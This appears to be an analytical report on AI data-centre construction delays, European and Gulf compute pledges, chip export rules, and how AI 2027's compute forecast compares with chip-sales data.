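Electrical equipment makes up less than 10% of a data centre's cost, but one missing transformer can delay the whole project. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg and Sightline, reports that deliveries of large transformers took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take five years. Asianet Newsable's *Global data centre buildout to slow, cancellations to rise* reports that the research firm Bernstein puts the wait for high-voltage transformers and switchgear at 80–100 weeks. Presumably five years is the worst case and Bernstein's figure is closer to the usual wait. Hyperscalers avoid some of the wait by ordering long before construction and paying in advance, so the shortage is worse for companies that order late.

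Sightline and SemiAnalysis agree that newer developers fall behind schedule the most. For example, DataOne's New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius was its first in the United States. DataOne promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. Suppliers had delivered late, and the cooling and electrical work took much longer than the building's shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW was complete in January or February, which they say was still very fast by industry standards.

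Connecting to the grid is another common problem. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* reports a survey of 400 industry professionals by the consultancy Turner & Townsend, in which 56% named access to electricity as a significant obstacle. More than half said a connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes longer. The survey was international, so the American figures may differ.

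There is less evidence that a general lack of money caused the delays. Bernstein considers power, not capital, the main limit on new sites, though financing did stop some projects, such as the Abilene expansion, and may stop more in future. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require data centres to commit to the grid for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. A developer that wants 500 MW could have to post $750 million before it knows whether it will use the power.

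Local opposition grew quickly during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centres in the midterm elections, and that 60% of adults said in the summer that they would be uncomfortable with a new one nearby. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that CBRE now ranks community engagement "on par with power procurement" as a constraint. Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, cites a count of 75 projects worth $130 billion that were "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter, which also combines two very different outcomes in one figure.

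Opposition can seriously delay even a project with a large customer. In New Mexico, where STACK is developing a Stargate campus for Oracle, the state environment department ordered a public hearing after about 7,155 comments on the gas turbines. Oracle switched to fuel cells, but these need gas from the pipeline that the state's Land Office had blocked, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. On 10 June Oracle still expected to hand over capacity in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029, which is later than Epoch AI's date for the completed campus.

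Construction bans had little effect on capacity due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the four Indiana counties with moratoriums had no data centres, and that Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. The argument that bans matter little was weaker by November, when Cleanview counted nine states whose governors or governors-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 41% of planned American capacity. But pauses mostly affect projects that haven't started. Rystad Energy expects a new pause in Texas to delay about 3 GW, whereas slow construction delays nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects for 2027–28.

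### What had opened by late 2026

The best test comes from SynMax, another company that sells satellite tracking of construction. Its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* starts from a list, saved on 8 September 2025, of 168 apparently American projects with 11 GW due by 30 June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that opened on time, so "half delayed" was about right for announced projects with a stated date.

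But roughly 10 GW opened across the whole market, because projects not yet on the list added 5.3 GW. (The capacity from listed and unlisted projects adds up to slightly more than SynMax's total.) Given normal building times, most of the unlisted projects must have been under construction when SynMax saved the list. Halving the announced total would have produced a forecast of 5.5 GW, which was far too low. The full announced total of 11 GW would have been close, but only because the missing projects made up for the late ones.

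Cleanview's figures suggest that roughly 9 GW of data centre capacity left the construction stage in the twelve months to November 2026, nearly all of it presumably by opening. About 29 GW was under construction at the start of that period, developers started another 38 GW, and 58 GW was still unfinished at the end. The 29 GW comes from Cleanview's rounded statement that capacity under construction had "doubled", so the true number leaving construction could be anywhere from 6 to 12 GW. Sightline had 12 GW due in 2026 and Jefferies had 24 GW, so 9 GW is either 75% or 38% of what was due. Neither percentage is a proper completion rate, because the three firms track different sites and may measure power differently. But 9 GW is more than twice the 4 GW that Sightline could see under construction in the United States in the spring, which supports SemiAnalysis's complaint about missing sites.

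Delays of this kind matter much more to a count for December 2026 than to a projection for 2031. Among the 100 SynMax projects whose announced dates looked too early, the average shift was 192 days. If every data centre in the world opened six months late, total capacity at the end of 2031 would be about 11% lower, given the 1.25-fold annual growth that Europe 2031 assumes for that year. Each country's share would stay much the same.

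A fall in new announcements is also weak evidence that construction will slow. Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that developers had added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter, and took this as a sign that projections of endless growth might fail. But construction starts reached a record 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026. They fell to 8.4 GW in the third quarter, then recovered, with 4.6 GW in October alone, including 450 MW for Microsoft in Abilene.

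## Public pledges and planned campuses in Europe and the Gulf

Few of the largest data centres announced for Europe and the Gulf have reached their planned opening dates, whereas in the United States people disagree about how many announced data centres open on time. The European and Gulf announcements still affect the projected American share, because Europe 2031 uses announced sites to estimate 21 GW for Europe and 11% for the rest of the world in 2031, and assigns the remainder to the United States.

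### Where the €200 billion was to come from

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Of this, €150 billion was private money. Fortune (2025) reported that a group of more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI company Mistral, said international investors had "earmarked" that sum for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years. Earmarking money does not oblige anyone to spend it, and AI-related opportunities could include software start-ups as well as data centres.

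Investors might also have spent much of the €150 billion anyway. The Tech Policy Press essay *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* raises this doubt. It notes that venture capitalists put a little over $10 billion into Europe's AI companies in 2024 and have since increased this to about $17.5 billion. Five years at the higher level would total $87.5 billion, roughly half of the pledge, without any investor changing its plans.

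The other €50 billion was public, but hardly any of it was new. The European Commission (2025) said its initial funding would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Tech Policy Press traces the whole €50 billion to programmes the EU had legislated before the summit. Moving money from research grants to infrastructure can still change what gets built, but adding InvestAI to the EU's existing programmes counts some of the money twice.

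### The gigafactories in late 2026

The most concrete part of InvestAI was €20 billion for AI gigafactories. *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) describes the original plan as five sites with at least 100,000 H100e each, with the fund covering about a third of the capital costs. That implies a total of €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. The EU's tender, published on 30 July 2026, offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven sites, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. The expected total has halved, and the average per site has fallen to about €4.3 billion.

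Even the €10 billion is a maximum. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the limits on EU funding for each project:

| Part of the tender | Projects | First phase, each | Second phase, each | Maximum EU funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Lot 2 | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

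The EU would contribute at most €5 billion, of which only €1 billion is for the first phase. Member states have to provide the rest of the €10 billion. According to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), a press release from the EU's joint supercomputing body, most of the public money will come from the EU budget that begins in 2028. A country's pledge lapses if the EU selects no site there, so adding up all the governments' pledges would overstate the money available.

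Public bodies will spend this money on computing time at the finished sites. EuroHPC JU calls these bodies an "anchor customer" whose purchases should help the builders raise private capital. Europe needs such a customer because it has only one leading AI lab, Mistral, and Hess and Sieker found that only leading labs generate enough work to fill clusters of this size. Hess and Sieker recommend planning for many smaller users instead.

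The bids also mix public and private money. EFE's *La Comisión Europea abre la convocatoria para crear hasta siete gigafactorías* reports that the Spanish government and the Catalan regional government together own 49% of the Spanish consortium. Counting all its shareholders' capital as private investment would misclassify almost half of it.

The EU first planned to open its gigafactory tender in December 2025, then in early 2026, with a decision that summer. The tender opened in July, with bids due on 12 November. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often bid at the last moment and 77 groups had earlier expressed interest.

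In the next extension, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. Some of the national money was evidently not yet secure. The Lot 2 deadline has since moved to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

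By early December 2026, the EU had not selected any consortium, and no gigafactory was being built with money from the tender. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027, and they will have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. The first sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028.

The EU is also setting up 19 smaller public "AI factories", mostly around its supercomputers, with up to 25,000 H100e each. Even if all 19 reached that maximum, they would have 475,000 H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates for Abilene. In 2025, the Commission put public support for these sites at €10 billion, which is separate from the €10 billion now on offer for gigafactories.

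Seven gigafactories of 100,000 H100e each would add 700,000 H100e, or about 0.6 GW of IT power with GB200 chips. The tender sets the minimum size as a number of processors, so newer chips could raise the total. But at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, even the full €30 billion would buy a little under 1 GW. Europe 2031's forecast of 21 GW therefore depends mainly on private projects.

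### Private sites near Paris and Prague

Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37% of European capacity by 2031, or about 7.7 GW. That figure may still include the gigawatt-scale site near Paris that Fluidstack had given up by June 2026. If so, the French total should be 1 GW (13%) lower, unless another company takes over the land and power, as Microsoft did in Abilene.

A Czech project is further along. Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* reports that České Radiokomunikace is already building the country's largest data centre near Prague and could expand it into a gigafactory if the EU selects its bid. The company has signed agreements with Multiverse Computing and Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts. This is better evidence of investment than a pledge, but only the data centre is under construction. If the bid succeeds, some lists will probably include the site twice, as a private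 data centre and as an EU gigafactory.

Multiverse also owns 4% of the Spanish consortium. If both bids cite Multiverse's need for computing capacity, they may include some of the same demand.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest Gulf project is the UAE-US AI Campus, announced when President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The plan was for 5 GW of data centres on one 26-square-kilometre site. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

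Reporters often confuse one phase of a campus with the whole campus. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, uses the name Stargate UAE for the whole 5 GW campus and gives a cost of more than $30 billion. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Epoch AI's rule of thumb supports the Reuters figure, since it implies a cost of about $27–32 billion for one gigawatt of facility power and about $136–158 billion for the whole campus.

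Reports also conflict on how much capacity would open first. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A month later, Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that officials expected 500 MW before the end of the year. Reuters again gave 200 MW in September. On 27 October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first 200 MW was still expected that year, but that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed. With about two months left in the year, there was thus no public confirmation that any of this capacity was running.

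The war with Iran did more to change the later phases. After the United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, so some chips counted as realised compute were probably unavailable for months. In an April video, the Iranian armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and also came under attack.

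Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. Four expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. That could be true of the first phase, which Reuters' sources expected to continue with some extra protection.

If the UAE adopts the new plan, a list of sites might show a cancelled 5 GW campus and several new projects, even though the country's total planned capacity had not changed. The cost and opening dates probably would change, because each site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. The National adds that splitting the chips across sites can slow large training runs.

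Electricity is another reason to separate the first phase from the rest. At full load, the full 5 GW campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE consumed in 2025. State-backed companies are building a 1 GW gas plant for data centres, and a solar and battery project due in 2027 will supply another 1 GW around the clock. Together they could power the first phase, but they would cover less than half of the full plan even if the campus received all the solar power.

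Other developers are already designing sites to withstand attack. Al Bayan's *«سينتكس» تخطط لمجمع ذكاء اصطناعي بسعة 200 ميجاواط في العين* describes a planned 200 MW site at Al Ain airport with fortified underground halls. No customer has made a binding commitment yet, and the site should start operating in 2028. The first phase of Stargate UAE is also 200 MW, so readers could confuse news about the two projects.

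### Chips licensed for the Gulf

In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. That many chips equal about 89,000 H100e and, at the power draw of the slightly older GB200, need about 73 MW of IT power. GB300s draw somewhat more, but this licence alone still looks too small to fill 200 MW in Abu Dhabi.

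The limit mattered less after July 2026, when the Commerce Department let the UAE government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The change removed an obstacle to building the campus but also made the campus harder to track, because there will be no new licences from which outsiders could infer the maximum number of chips G42 could import.

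The Saudi projects are less advanced. Europe 2031 counts Saudi announcements of 1.5 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW, or 3.5 GW in total. Humain's licence covers enough chips for about 2% of that total, and a licence does not show how many chips Humain has bought or installed. Saudi Arabia is also outside the favoured group of countries that the UAE joined in July. More licences could follow, but in late 2026 the announcements were much better evidence of what Saudi Arabia wanted to build than of the capacity it would be supplied with.

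### Who hosts compute and who controls it

A campus in Abu Dhabi adds to the UAE's compute when chips are counted by location, but counting by owner, user or supplier can give a different result. Suppose, hypothetically, that an Emirati company owns the buildings and 40% of the chips at a completed 1 GW campus there, and an American cloud company owns the other 60%. An American AI lab rents 80% of the capacity, and Emirati customers use the rest. An American supplier provides all of the chips. The partners in Stargate UAE may divide that campus quite differently.

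| Counting rule | Credited to the UAE | Credited to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 1,000 MW | 0 MW |
| Owner of the chips | 400 MW | 600 MW |
| Main user | 200 MW | 800 MW |
| Power to block further chip exports | 0 MW | 1,000 MW |

Each row assigns capacity on a different basis, so mixing rows counts some capacity twice. Crediting the UAE with 1,000 MW by location and the United States with 600 MW by ownership, for example, counts a 1 GW campus as 1.6 GW.

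Counting a single campus by operator instead of location has little effect on world shares. Moving all 5 GW planned in Abu Dhabi from one country's total to another's would change each country's share of Europe 2031's 373 GW by 1.3 percentage points. Changing the rule for every campus has a larger effect. Europe 2031 places 62 GW outside the United States and China. If American companies operated 48% of that capacity, the proportion by investment value that Richardson and colleagues found for projects abroad, they would run another 30 GW, and the American share would be 76% by operator, compared with 68% by location. The 76% is illustrative, since the 48% is a rough figure.

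The US government's power to block exports is greatest before the chips arrive, so the last row of the table needs the most care. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the July rule works by approving individual companies. The US government could presumably withdraw an approval and stop the next shipment. Once the chips are installed, the UAE government has power over the land, the electricity supply and the staff, so the US would find it harder to take back a running cluster than to refuse a new one.

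The United States is also trying to extend its influence over installed chips. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of capacity on American chips to companies based in China. It also reports that the Commerce Department rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have added to South-East Asia's total in a count by location, but might have been counted as Chinese in a count by ownership.

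The gigafactories would be in Europe and probably European-owned. Orru, in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*, reports that the Commission wanted European companies to hold a majority in each consortium. But American companies may take part, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the chips would have to come from abroad. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the consortia access to hardware. European ownership would make it harder for an American cloud company to withdraw its service but would not guarantee access to the next generation of chips.

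### Completion rates for promises not yet due

No gigafactory is running, and by late October nobody had publicly confirmed that any part of Stargate UAE was running. A completion rate of 0% would be misleading, because nearly all of the capacity is due in later years. Among these public plans, only the first stage in Abu Dhabi has a stated opening date in 2026. If exactly 200 MW opens there by 31 December, the completion rate will be 100% measured against the figure Reuters reported, 40% against the figure in Zawya, and 4% against the whole campus.

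One stage of one project is too little evidence to estimate a general rate. Two other cases, Fluidstack's cancelled site and Khazna's data centre in Ajman, which missed its first opening date, suggest that the rate is well below 100%, but they are not a representative sample. The American rate of roughly 65–75% for 2025 could serve as a stand-in. It would reduce Europe's 21 GW to 14–16 GW, or about 4% of the world total instead of 5.6%. This rate is probably optimistic for Europe, since the American projects were due within a year and many of the European ones are due in 2030 or 2031. A rate of 30% would fit the evidence so far equally well and would leave Europe with about 6 GW.

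The Gulf announcements are large but make up only a small part of the world total. The UAE and Saudi plans add up to 8.5 GW, about a fifth of what Europe 2031 assigns to the rest of the world. If only the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi opened by 2031 and nothing replaced the other 7.5 GW, the rest of the world's share would fall from 11% to 9%, and the American share, which is calculated as the remainder, would rise by two percentage points.

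## AI 2027: a compute forecast compared with chip sales

Most of the European and Gulf capacity is not due for years, so there is little to test yet. AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of AI more capable than people, is easier to test because chip sales data already cover almost half of its forecast period. The AI Futures Project, whose later work was adapted in Europe 2031, published the scenario in April 2025 with a forecast of the world's AI compute at the end of each year to 2027.

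In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its coding and then its research during 2027, and its AIs soon surpass people at almost everything. A Chinese rival stays three to six months behind. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity. The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had some reputation as a forecaster. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, an earlier forecast of his reads like a slightly garbled history of the next four years. OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote it, and he broke with the company in 2024.

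### From 10 million to 100 million H100e

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025) estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and projected about 100 million by the end of 2027. The stock would grow roughly 2.25 times a year, which Dean split into better chips (1.35 times) and more chips (1.65 times).

The first factor extends Epoch AI's historical trend in computing performance for a given area of silicon. The second is Dean's judgement about two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. He expected manufacturers to double their raw capacity in both each year but to lose a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, leaving growth of about 1.65-fold a year. He did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, but thought wafers would then slow growth in chip production to about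 1.25-fold a year. With chips still improving 1.35-fold a year, compute production would grow only 1.7-fold a year, so the forecast does not support extending the 2.25-fold rate to 2030.

For 2026, Dean expected factories to produce the silicon area of 16 million H100s, at 1.64 times the H100's efficiency, which gives about 26 million H100e. For 2027, Dean expected the area of 25 million H100s at 2.4 times the efficiency, or 60 million H100e. About 5 million of the 2027 total depends on the AI 2027 scenario, because Dean raised the efficiency figure from 2.2 to 2.4, assuming that AI would help companies design specialised chips.

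### The forecast and the sales total

Compute that starts at 10 million H100e in March 2025 and grows 2.25 times a year reaches 18.4 million in December 2025 (10 million × 2.25^0.75). Dean's table lists 18 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, which is 9% more than the calculated figure and 11% more than the one in Dean's table.

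According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing capacity of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. It started from about 12 million H100e, so it must have reached about 31 million by mid-2026.

| End of | 2.25-fold annual growth | Dean's table | Chips sold, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 12.2 million | – | 12 million |
| September 2025 | 15.0 million | – | 16 million |
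| December 2025 | 18.4 million | 18 million | 20 million |
| June 2026 | 27.6 million | – | 31 million |
| December 2026 | 41.3 million | 40 million | – |
| December 2027 | 93 million | 100 million | – |

Sales were one to two months ahead of the forecast. That lead is too small to mean much, since most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend about 1.5-fold either way from the median. The forecast and the sales data also define H100e slightly differently. Dean's measure accounts for the precision of each calculation, while Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, though the two usually give similar ratios between chips.

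Dean was closer on the total than on its growth. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies just under 7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million at that date and forecast 2.1-fold growth over the year. His starting figure seems to have been too high and his growth rate too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. However, Epoch AI's records may exaggerate the growth because they begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other makers, and leave out some older chips.

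The forecast and the data are not entirely independent, because Dean used Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency and commented on a draft of Epoch AI's article about the laboratories. But the sales total is based mainly on Nvidia's revenue and disclosures, which neither Dean nor Epoch AI controls.

Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites a lower world total from Stanford University's AI Index, equivalent to 17.1 million H100s in early 2026, which would make Dean's 18 million about 5% too high. But the index also gives annual growth of 3.3-fold and an Nvidia share of over 60%, the same figures that Epoch AI published for its own data, so the 17.1 million looks like an earlier version of the same estimate rather than a separate measurement.

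Dean's forecast of 40 million H100e for December 2026 looks likely to be met. Chip makers sold about 8 million H100e in the second half of 2025 and 11 million in the first half of 2026. If they sold only 11 million again in the second half, the total would reach 42 million.

The 100 million is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would bring the total to about 120 million at the end of 2027. Half-year additions rose from 8 to 11 million, which is only 1.9-fold a year and would bring the total to about 95 million. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, which favours the higher figure. The half-year amounts are differences between rounded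 totals, so the range of 95 to 120 million is rough.

### Sold, running and powered

Dean called his total the compute "available" but calculated it from production, so sales are the fairest test of his model. However, OpenBrain could use only chips that were running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go into service, and about 12 million if they take two. The forecast was 15% above the first estimate and 53% above the second.

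A lag of one quarter seems the better assumption. CoreWeave told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Any gap between a booked sale and delivery adds to the lag. With a one-quarter lag, running compute reached 18.4 million H100e around late February 2026, two months later than Dean forecast. So Dean slightly underestimated production and slightly overestimated usable compute.

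Dean's electricity forecast was much less accurate. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but the Stanford figure reported by Business Today is 29.6 GW, of which the chips account for 11.8 GW. If demand continues to exceed his forecast by the same proportion, it will be more than 120 GW at the end of 2027, when he projected 62 GW. Spending also rose faster than he forecast. He expected the industry to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, whereas Epoch AI wrote in May that annual spending would approach $1 trillion during 2026. The chips came on schedule but needed twice as much power as he expected, and apparently more money, so delays in grid connections threaten the second half of the forecast more than his table suggests.

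H100e are a weaker guide to running finished models than to training them, so Dean used memory bandwidth instead to estimate how many AI workers OpenBrain could run. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. By that measure, the chips sold had 4.6 times the capacity of a year earlier, compared with 2.6 times in H100e. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов*, a Russian news report on the finding, one GB300 counts as eight of the older H200s on this index, largely because memory and the connections between chips matter more.

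The index measures potential capacity, and according to the same report (2026), GB300s achieved about half the calculated throughput in a test with the open-weight model Kimi K3. The index can't be used to check Dean's year-end totals because those are in H100e. But AI 2027 is about hundreds of thousands of AI agents doing research in parallel, and the world's capacity to run such agents may be growing faster than the H100e figures show.

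### Why a fivefold lead shrinks

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It argued that having five times as much compute as China did not necessarily give the United States a huge lead, because a country's total matters less than how much one project can use.

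American compute is divided among many companies. The essay estimates that Google, the largest owner, has about 15% of the world total and OpenAI has 5–10%. In the scenario, China starts merging its companies' compute in 2026 and gathers 10% of the world total in a single national project. The leading American company grows to 15–20% through ordinary competition. It then has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which keeps it slightly ahead.

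Epoch AI's estimates of what the leading laboratories use provide a check on the American half of this argument. The H100e figures come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the share assumes that 16 million H100e were running.

| Laboratory | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
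| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Dean expected the leading company to be using 9% of 18 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million. OpenAI's 1.74 million is close to that, though the interval is wide and DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI.

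A share of 15–20% by the end of 2027 is also plausible. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's for two more years, its share will rise from 11% to 19%. Laboratories can also raise their share by renting existing data centres. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e.

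Companies can't grow faster than the industry indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total have about 80% after five years. After that they can hardly outgrow the industry, and keeping up fourfold growth would require annual spending to more than double from perhaps $1 trillion. In Dean's forecast, the five American laboratories are part of the way to this limit by 2027, using over 60% of the world's compute. They were using about 38% at the end of 2025. Much of the rest presumably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and uses such as image generation and recommendation systems.

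The forecast for China has weaker support. The essay bases its national shares on the sample of 500 supercomputers. In the scenario, China has 15% of world compute and puts two thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into one project. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of China's share is about 10%, so a project of that size would need every AI chip in the country. If China put two thirds of that 10% into one project, the leading American company would have two to three times as much compute as the project.

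The AI Futures Project described some of its assumptions as generous to China, including that the United States would continue to enforce its chip controls badly. It did not account for the US government approving sales, which could raise China's total without any smuggling. The Trump administration has since approved sales of the H200.

A larger problem is converting a compute advantage into months of lead. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, similar to the American leader's smallest advantage over China in the scenario. Yet in its review of that year, the AI Futures Project judged that the top American companies were at most two months apart. Ideas spread faster between companies in San Francisco than across the Pacific, so the scenario's gap of three to six months could still be right. But the American experience suggests that a 1.5-fold compute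 advantage doesn't guarantee a lead of any particular length.

### How the authors graded 2025

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what happened. For each quantitative prediction, the group calculated a pace of progress, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. The aggregate was 58–66%, depending on the method, which the group summarised as roughly 65%. It considered most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

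The group combined the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, where growth was mostly on schedule. In a hypothetical case where all seven compute predictions scored 100% and the other eight, two in each of four categories, scored 50%, the mean would be 73% over predictions but 60% over categories.

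The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure because it already had a fairly good idea of how much compute there would be. It was mostly uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute would make AI, and capabilities can be tracked directly. The lower figure is a sensible choice for judging the whole scenario, but for judging compute alone, the compute predictions themselves are more useful than either average.

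One of those forecasts may have been wrong. Dean had expected the leading company to begin a training run four times the size of its previous one in the summer of 2025. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The world's stock of chips can therefore grow as forecast even if companies don't use the chips as forecast.

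Other results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. The group also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

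### Can forecasters mark their own work?

The graders had discretion over which version of the forecast to use, and one result depended heavily on that choice. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. This length grew at 104% of the pace forecast by a central run of the AI Futures Project's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error. The group disclosed both figures, but a strict grader would use the published graph because that was what readers saw.

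Readers of the grading raised a similar objection about the qualitative predictions. One gave a B or B minus to the prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", pointing out that the scenario hadn't defined the word. The same reader asked how the group could grade its claim about the leading company's advantage without naming the leader. Another noted that data on how much AI speeds up research are scarce and are mostly people's own impressions.

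The group's best reply is that it published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and its result, so anyone can rescore them under different rules. It also used the less flattering average as its headline figure. Both choices counter the suspicion that the group graded itself to look good, but they do not solve the problem of vague wording. To solve that, forecasters would need to agree on definitions and an outside judge before the events happen.

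AI 2027 should also be compared with other forecasts, because a prediction can be wrong and still better than the alternatives. In an article written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted the events of 2025. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. AI 2027 had predicted more than $16 billion for OpenAI alone, though it was published a few months after the survey and drew on newer figures. The survey, like AI 2027, was too high on SWE-bench Verified, with a forecast of 88% for the end of the year against a result of about 81%.

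Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University, called the scenario's narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, disagreed with its dates but thought it had started an important discussion. Neither comment is very relevant to the chip forecast, which Dean described as relatively independent of the story. For the same reason, the accuracy of the chip forecast is weak evidence for superintelligence in 2027.

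### Nine months after the grade

The grading came soon after the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts later. The Independent reported that the group's model, updated in December 2025, put superintelligence in 2034, while Kokotajlo's own prediction was "around 2030". In February, the group wrote that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, it put the transition between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

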